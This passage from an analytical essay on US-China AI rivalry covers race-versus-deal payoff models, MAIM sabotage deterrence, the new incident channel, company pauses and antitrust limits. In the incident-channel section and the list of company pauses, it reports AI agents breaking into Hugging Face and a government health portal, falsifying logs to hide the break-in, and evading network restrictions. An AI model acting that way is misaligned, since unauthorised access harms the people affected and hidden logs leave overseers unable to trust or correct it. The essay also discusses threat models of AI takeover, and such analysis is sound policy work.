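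In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, an "entente", should win by scaling up AI quickly, protecting its supply of chips and keeping the best chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and offer countries that supported it a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. The resulting arrangement could be fairly inclusive, but the founders would have set its terms from a position of strength.

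In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly, but by September 2026 he was putting much more weight on slowing down. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He may still have wanted democracies to be ahead, since a coalition could take the first two steps and keep its lead.

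The US government did not change its position when he did. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Rendall and colleagues report that, within days of Amodei's essay, Trump was insisting that the country led China and everyone else and would continue to. They add that his administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader in the race being willing to give up part of its lead for safety.

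### Could rivalry keep the peace?

Some writers think competition could make the world safer even if nobody wins. Sarah Kreps wants to shorten the ambiguous period before AGI, and she also argues, in a collection with colleagues, that AGI could calm crises. Governments could use it to simulate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on politics at home, or the chance that a proxy conflict would spread. If rivals built their own simulators but agreed on common formats and tests, each would have a better idea of how the other would interpret its actions.

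Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But American officials knew by 1961 that they were far ahead in missiles, and this knowledge did not prevent the Cuban crisis a year later. Kreps could reply that each side was still unsure of the other's intentions, but a faster AI race would not remove that uncertainty.

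She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while many forecasters now expect it within ten. If they are right, the ambiguous period will be fairly short even without a deliberate race. She also concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

A second argument is that equality between rivals makes agreement possible. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026), from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, puts China about seven months behind the United States, or 2.7 per cent in model performance. It treats this as near parity and welcomes it, because nuclear weapons were used in war when only one country had them, and the superpowers negotiated controls on their spread after the Soviet Union had caught up. It concludes that parity is "likely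 a prerequisite" for progress on governing AI.

One historical case is weak evidence for such a general claim. The superpowers also needed the scare of the Cuban missile crisis before they negotiated seriously, and African Futures and Innovation fears that effective AI rules may likewise have to wait for a disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, competitors who are nearly equal are more tempted to sprint because a little extra speed can decide the result. A seven-month gap could also become very large if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

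Neither argument does much to support the case for winning. If parity encourages agreement, a large American lead hinders it. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to watch each other, which a government trying to win has reason to prevent. The two also disagree about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kreps favors them because outsiders can audit them, while African Futures and Innovation wants to end the release of open-weight frontier models because terrorists could modify them and nobody could switch them off.

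### What the winner might not get

Even a country that builds AGI first may not be able to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to imagine AI passing through a long series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15, but it does not follow that it could overpower one at level 29. A decisive strategic advantage may require a very large lead, and rivals have several ways to keep the lead small:

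- They can train their own models on the answers that the leader's models give to paying customers.
- They can steal the models. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest would stop the best-equipped states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.
- They can sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.
- They can rely on large stocks of weapons such as drones, which the leader would still need factories to match.

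Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, adds that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if it coped better with the disruption AI caused.

An intelligence explosion might give one country a large lead before its rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same speed would make the AI harder to control, and that a country gains no advantage from an AI it has lost control of. Suppose an intelligence explosion had a 60 per cent chance of producing a decisive lead, and the leader then had a 50 per cent chance of keeping control. The chance of a country coming to dominate others this way would be only 30 per cent, though that may still be enough to tempt a government to try or to frighten its rivals.

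The winner also shares the risk of disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong goals take over, someone misuses systems that work as intended, a rival starts a preventive war, repeated disruptions cause society to break down, or people gradually hand power to AI because competition rewards them for it. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the total risk would be about 23 per cent, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 19 per cent. The five may not be independent, but a country could still face most of the danger after solving alignment.

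Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the claim that safety research needs rapid progress. Much of that research tests models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and such tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails. Racing would bring more capable models sooner, but if it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have only half as long to learn from each generation before the next arrived. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better models may not speed them up much. This reply is weaker if the leader in the race would slow down at the critical moment, as Aschenbrenner hoped.

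Their last objection is that racing provokes rivals to race. In their final payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, whatever the government does. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, slightly more than the 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from holding back. But if racing would cut that chance to 10 per cent, racing is worth only 1.2, and a government that ignores its influence on its rival will wrongly choose to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no government could be certain of that.

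### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI without making superintelligence a national race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models had open weights. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

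Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose research both papers cite, found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the idea of a race to superintelligence. He concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted this idea almost entirely on their own. Many of them work in the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in promoting it. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. The industry could still be right about the race, but its warnings need independent support.

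There is some evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 about growing Chinese discussion of superintelligence. They also limit their conclusion to China's public statements and behaviour, and a secret programme might leave few public traces. The public signs are also ambiguous. A Chinese company may release an open-weight model because it is behind and wants users, and a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips may spend less than it would like. Low spending and open releases may therefore reflect what China is able to do more than what it wants to do.

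American behaviour is inconsistent too. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and it allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on staying ahead would probably not do that. Chinese observers who judge the United States only by its slogans will probably overestimate how single-mindedly it is racing, and American observers could make the same mistake about China.

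The evidence weakens the assumption that a rival is already racing, but it is less useful for predicting whether one will race later. If Chinese developers suddenly stopped publishing their models, or the government concentrated the country's best chips and researchers in one closed project, that would be a good reason to reconsider. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could itself cause such changes.

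### Racing compared with a deal

Invented numbers can help to show what the choice depends on. Suppose a government values its own victory at 1, a rival's victory at 0.3, and a disaster that ruins both at 0. If it races, it has a 70 per cent chance of finishing ahead of its rival, and there is a 30 per cent risk of disaster whoever is ahead. Racing is worth

0.7 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.553.

The first 0.7 is the chance of avoiding disaster. Now suppose the government could make a deal with only a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If disaster is avoided, the deal is worth 0.8, less than victory because the government would have to share. If the deal lasts, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

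The deal might also collapse after the rival had used it to catch up. The government would then have to race with only a 40 per cent chance of winning, which is worth

0.7 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.406.

If the chance of collapse is *q*, the deal is better than racing as long as

(1 − *q*) × 0.72 + *q* × 0.406 > 0.553.

This is true if *q* is below about 53 per cent, so a government could expect the deal to fail nearly half the time and still be right to sign it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

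| Change in the example | Value of racing | The deal is better if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 53% |
| Racing gives a 90% chance of winning | 0.65 | 22% |
| Racing provokes the rival, which cuts the chance of winning to 50% | 0.46 | 84% |
| The race has a 10% chance of ending in a war worth 0 to both | 0.50 | 63% |
| The deal is no safer than racing | 0.55 | 5% |
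| The deal is worth 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 0.55 | Racing is always better |
| Collapse leaves only a 10% chance of winning | 0.55 | 36% |
| A rival's victory is worth 0 | 0.49 | 52% |

The choice depends most on how much safer a deal would be than racing. If both carried the same 30 per cent risk of disaster, the government would need to be about 95 per cent sure the deal would last. Someone who thinks careful companies can make AI safe at full speed therefore has a good reason to prefer racing, even without being especially hostile to China.

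How bad it would be to lose has little effect by itself on the choice between racing and making a deal. If a government considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction, both a race it might lose and a deal that might collapse look worse, and the two effects nearly cancel out. But such a government would probably also place less value on a deal to share power with that rival. If the deal is worth less than about 0.61, racing is better even if the deal is certain to last.

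A strong leader has less reason to sign a deal that requires it to give up part of the prize. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader is often readier to pause than a close competitor, but that leader keeps most of its advantage during the pause. A leader would more readily accept a deal that slowed both sides and preserved their relative positions, though the laggard would probably be less willing to sign it.

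### Threatening to disable a rival's superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a race for monopoly and reliance on trust. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, because a rival that controlled the system could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War.

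A country would threaten to escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. In nuclear deterrence a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it would act before its rival's AI system was ready. This is why MAIM's defenders compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, would clearly justify disruption. Ordinary use of AI to help human researchers would not count. An intelligence recursion is the most plausible way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and also a likely way to lose control.

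Such a standoff would be stable because each side should expect a bid for monopoly to fail and decide not to make one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could protect itself better, but the time and money spent would slow its research. Sabotage can discourage a state from trying again even if it doesn't know who was responsible.

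They also want rival governments to manage the standoff by discussing which activities they consider intolerable, agreeing on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and not fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that countries should build data centres away from cities. Inspections could come later. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals will accept inspections only if they already have some way to stop a country that cheats, so the two see deterrence as a practical route to cooperation.

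### Would the threat work?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM would be stable. One of their objections is that the threat of sabotage adds little punishment. A government loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

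Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of disabling it, the project is still worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 on average. The threat of sabotage deters it only if the chance of success for the saboteurs is above 80 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined government would also have to pay for protection, which would slow it down. If protection doubled the cost to 40, any chance of sabotage above 60 per cent would be enough to deter the project. But effective protection also lowers the chance of sabotage, so the extra cost may not deter anyone.

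Carrying out the threat could be very difficult. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to get better at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. If AI secured the leading projects against cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware would also gradually reduce the need for huge data centres, so they expect deterrence to delay superintelligence at most.

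Another problem is that no single event marks the moment at which AI becomes intolerably dangerous. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat.

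Intelligence recursion is a more definite threshold than AGI, but still hard to observe from outside. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, so companies may move from assisted to fully automated research by small steps. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion. Spies would notice a real one 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. When they report a recursion, the chance that it is real is

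(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.

Even with fairly good intelligence, about two alarms in three would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that had not crossed the line. But waiting for proof might mean acting too late, especially if a recursion took only days or weeks, as David Abecassis of MIRI fears. Rehman and colleagues therefore warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

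Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check the evidence and start with milder measures. Better inspections could also support an earlier red line. They deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have said, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has taken down the US power grid. But a recursion could begin inside a laboratory without the visible damage of a grid failure. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for reasons other than deterrence.

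Their broader reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that belong to superintelligence itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without a doctrine, so they think it is better to discuss the limits beforehand. A government that said nothing might indeed still strike, but one that has publicly promised to stop a recursion may feel obliged to act on weak evidence to protect its credibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether MAIM or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

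### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", would reverse MAIM's central threat by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Since neither could rely on the promise alone, both would also collect better intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents.

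MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable so that each country can stop the other, whereas Mazarr wants countries to disperse, conceal and defend them so that nobody is tempted to strike first. He argues that this is closer to what kept the Cold War from turning nuclear, because each superpower knew it could not destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

Mazarr's proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and through several technical approaches. New discoveries would still need testing, and new weapons would still need factories. No single step should therefore give one country control over the rest, and each side would have time to respond. If recursive self-improvement instead gave one country an overwhelming advantage within months, a promise not to attack would probably be very hard to keep, and well-protected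 data centres would make it harder to stop that country.

Frelinger and Mueller propose preparing to withstand the transition at any speed, without trying to win the race or slow the transition. The resilience and defences they recommend would make a rival's breakthrough less likely to cause a disaster or provoke a war. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer benefits, such as shared technology, that make peace more attractive. Retaliation is the least reliable of these if the attack is covert, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

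A country can begin this approach without its rival's consent, which is a great advantage. The approach also remains useful if AGI turns out less powerful than many people expect. But protection against foreign attack does not make a country's own AI safe. Two countries with secure data centres could still race, and either could lose control of its AI. Riding out the transition therefore addresses the danger of war better than the danger of accidents.

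### Using strength to get cooperation

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) agrees with the advocates of strength that goodwill alone will not end an arms race, but argues that a country can instead use pressure to push its rival toward an arrangement that benefits both. He gives illustrative payoffs of 95 to each side for mutual security, 100 for dominating a rival and −100 for being dominated. When both seek dominance, each faces deep uncertainty, which he writes as "±100?".

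A bid for dominance that ends in either complete victory or complete defeat is worth more than the 95 from cooperation only if the chance of victory is above 97.5 per cent. Almost nobody could be that confident in an AI race. But taken literally, the payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma, which Drexler's argument has to overcome. If one side chooses security while the other seeks dominance, the side seeking dominance gets 100, slightly more than it would get from cooperation. If both sides seek dominance, an even chance of winning is worth 0, which is better than being dominated.

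Drexler's solution is to make cheating less likely to succeed. He expects advanced AI to design and build defensive systems on a huge scale, and to provide ways to verify that they are not suitable for attack. Suppose dominance is worth 100, defeat −100 and continued cooperation 95. If the defences gave a surprise bid for dominance even a 5 per cent chance of ending in defeat, the bid would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, less than cooperation. Dominance is worth only slightly more than cooperation in this example because Drexler assumes abundance, and he admits that this leaves out the pleasure of defeating an enemy or recovering sacred territory.

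He thinks rivals may fail to see this opportunity, or may have military institutions that know only how to compete. Pressure could help overcome both obstacles. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to impose a punishment that may also harm the country imposing it. A warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway, for example that an unlimited AI race could end in the rival's destruction. If a country understood that mutual security was possible and still rejected it, that would suggest hostile aims, and its rival would naturally arm faster.

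Industries and AI systems built for competition would still be useful in this plan, because countries can turn them to defence. That gives advocates of strength something to offer as well as a threat. It also gives Amodei's 2024 carrot-and-stick strategy a less one-sided goal, since both sides would keep their independence and neither would have to accept the other's superiority.

The plan depends heavily on defence being possible. Drexler's claim that advanced AI "properly positioned, can thwart anything" is a hope about future technology, and nobody has yet built the systems he describes. His own account of the arms race raises a more immediate problem. When nobody can measure the balance of power, he observes, a country seeking peace through strength looks just like one seeking superiority. A rival under pressure may therefore decide to race harder. To avoid that, the stronger side would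 have to accept visible limits on its own offensive weapons before it was certain the other would do the same.

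## What have governments and companies agreed so far?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly accepted limits on the AI it may build. By the end of November 2026, the two had agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also described an understanding about military AI. None of these measures slows AI development. Some companies have stopped parts of their work for weeks at a time, but each did so alone and can resume when it chooses.

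### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) says they signed an agreement. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, calls it a consensus on a principle (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Sun's description is more accurate, because each government announced the understanding in its own account of the meeting.

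The promise was easy to make, since neither leader had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also doesn't stop a leader from acting on a faulty AI warning. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries review their nuclear systems step by step to identify where AI is dangerous, and ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. But he expects little openness about such sensitive weapons soon, and neither country can currently check what the other has automated.

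### A dialogue and an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them. The first new session took place in New York that September. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that it was part of the two countries' trade negotiations, under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

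Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry described much the same agreement but used the term AI.

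The agreement commits the governments to talk but does not specify what either must report. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

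They also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the White House announcement, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quoted a Chinese spokesman who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two positions are compatible while the talks cover only accidents, but they would conflict if either side proposed rules for other countries.

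### What happened in November?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second promise is narrower. A drone that selects its own target makes a military decision, but its commander may not consider one drone strike a major action. Bessent also said in the interview that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which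 fits the narrower promise.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This aim is broader and does not specifically mention military operations. The word "involved" is also weak. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

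Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

It is less clear whether officials held their own session. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for the 27th (from context, 27 November). Neither government appears to have published any results. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the military understanding would work. The known results are therefore a meeting between the leaders and two spoken announcements from the American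 side.

### What would an incident channel need?

Such a channel could help governments tell AI accidents from attacks. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack. In a collection with colleagues, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, worries that governments will increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts.

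Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn its rival about an incident it has not heard of, and the company may not know about it either. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

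The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but obliges each country to admit more of its mistakes.

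Someone has to receive these messages, and Triolo wants that to be dedicated technical staff, possibly in the countries' AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The last requirement is protection for sensitive information. A useful warning may have to identify the system that failed and describe what the AI did to it, which reveals both a weakness and a capability to a rival. Triolo thinks that the channel could work even in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect what they share.

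Some invented numbers show why domestic reporting matters so much. Suppose a government discovers an intrusion from its rival and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it was deliberate. It believes the rival reports 80 per cent of its accidents, and that after a deliberate attack the rival would falsely claim an accident 30 per cent of the time. If the rival reports an accident, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to

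(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 20%.

If the rival stays silent, the chance rises to

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 70%.

If the rival's companies are careless and it actually reports only half its accidents, the other half will look like probable attacks. A channel with poor reporting behind it could make some accidents more dangerous than they would be with no channel, because without one, nobody would expect a report or treat its absence as a sign of an attack.

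### Expert dialogues and shared research

Unofficial talks continued while the official ones stopped and started. Tsinghua's security centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of discussion on AI and international security since October 2019, and have published three reports on terminology. Werbach describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from both countries discuss extreme risks.

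Agreeing on terms is slow, but officials will need shared terms if they want to define an "incident". Retired officers and academics can also discuss things that serving officials cannot, such as how a commander might use AI in a nuclear crisis. But they cannot commit their governments to anything, and they lack access to most of the secrets an agreement would have to cover. Sun regards such talks as a supplement to official ones. It is hard to tell how much the talks have achieved, because the people who describe their value, including Xiao and Sun, often work for the institutions that run them.

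Rivals could also do some safety research together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues judge possible projects by the risk that they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They find that shared protocols for safe practice and research into ways of verifying claims about AI may be suitable.

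By these criteria, a topic that sounds harmless may not be. Two countries can compare procedures for deciding when a model is safe to release without showing each other any models. But if they compare the questions they use to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, they may reveal which steps are hardest and how far their own models have progressed. The exchange on testing that Bessent hopes for could involve either kind of comparison.

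Werbach sees room for the United States and China to cooperate on common standards for evaluating AI, and on research into tracing open-weight models that criminals have misused. But he doubts that either country will give up AI for finding unknown software flaws, recruiting spies or disrupting an enemy's systems, since these are useful to its own military and intelligence services. He also suggests that the two governments might cooperate on government uses of AI that many other democracies want to restrict, such as facial recognition. Such cooperation could make it easier for each government to control its own citizens.

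### What companies have promised

AI companies have made more specific commitments than governments, although most are voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of the best-known commitments. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under its revised safety policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

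The change keeps Anthropic from falling behind by stopping alone, but a rule that requires a company to stop only when it is well ahead of all the others could not produce a general pause. Even if every company adopted it, at most one would have to stop, and none would if the leading companies were close together.

In practice both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work later that year, despite close competition:

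- OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and using its most capable models with tools, after an agent had evaded its network restrictions. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

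These pauses show that a leading company can stop without an agreement when its own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that one would stop over a danger that has not yet appeared. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

Amodei's call in September for pacing led to a more lasting pledge. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This can reassure competitors only if the evaluators are free to share their findings outside the company.

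On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. It includes more companies than the evaluator pledge but does not require any of them to slow down.

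### When is an agreement to slow down illegal?

Competition law makes it harder for companies to coordinate a pause than to pause separately. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay new products is similar to a cartel's agreement to limit output.

Safety concerns may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A narrow agreement, for example on a common safety test, might be easier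 to defend, since companies often legally set technical standards together.

Any company may still legally pause on its own, and competitors may jointly ask the government to impose a limit on all of them. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits. Congress could remove the uncertainty by exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

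Companies might also pace themselves by watching each other, without a contract, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. American law generally allows companies to respond independently to what their competitors do, but exchanging detailed development plans to make this easier could raise legal problems. Relying on findings published by outside evaluators would probably be safer than having executives call each other.

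### How much more is possible?

The steps differ in what they cost, how much each party must reveal, and whether it can act alone.

| Step | Cost to each party | What it must reveal | Does it need others to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Low | Nothing, unless others want to check | No |
| Expert dialogue | Very low | Only what the experts choose to share | Yes, but not governments |
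| Incident channel | Low | Accidents, and possibly weaknesses | Yes, the other government |
| Joint research on verification | Low | Little, if the work avoids secret models | Yes, at least one partner |
| Evaluators inside a company | Moderate | Internal models, to the evaluators | No |
| Pausing alone | High if rivals continue | Nothing | No |
| Slowing down together | Lost progress, but less lost ground | How fast each party is really moving | Yes, all close competitors |

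Governments have so far agreed only to the less demanding steps, none of which requires either country to show the other its best AI or give up an advantage. Companies have taken more demanding steps, but only ones they could take alone.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to accept limits. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also said that Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right about Trump, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks when both sides most need them.

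Even McGuire thinks dialogue can help the governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson told VOA before the Shenzhen meeting that a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting by discussing how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. Neither step requires much trust. A government that promptly reports a real accident also gives its rival some evidence of how it will behave next time.

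The record partly supports this view. The nuclear understanding came six months after the Geneva talks, and according to Bessent, the same principle also applies to other major military operations. But the talks lapsed after Geneva, and two years later the governments had to start a new dialogue. Confidence between officials can disappear when they leave office, which is a reason to put even small agreements in writing.

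The current dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the threats to the improved relationship. A trade dispute that stops Bessent and He from meeting could also stop the AI talks, unless the incident channel has its own staff and rules by then.

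## What would a binding agreement contain, and could it be checked?

Two groups of researchers have worked out what a much stricter deal between the United States and China could contain. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles with a commentary on each. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down but keep developing it, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

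### The two proposals side by side

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
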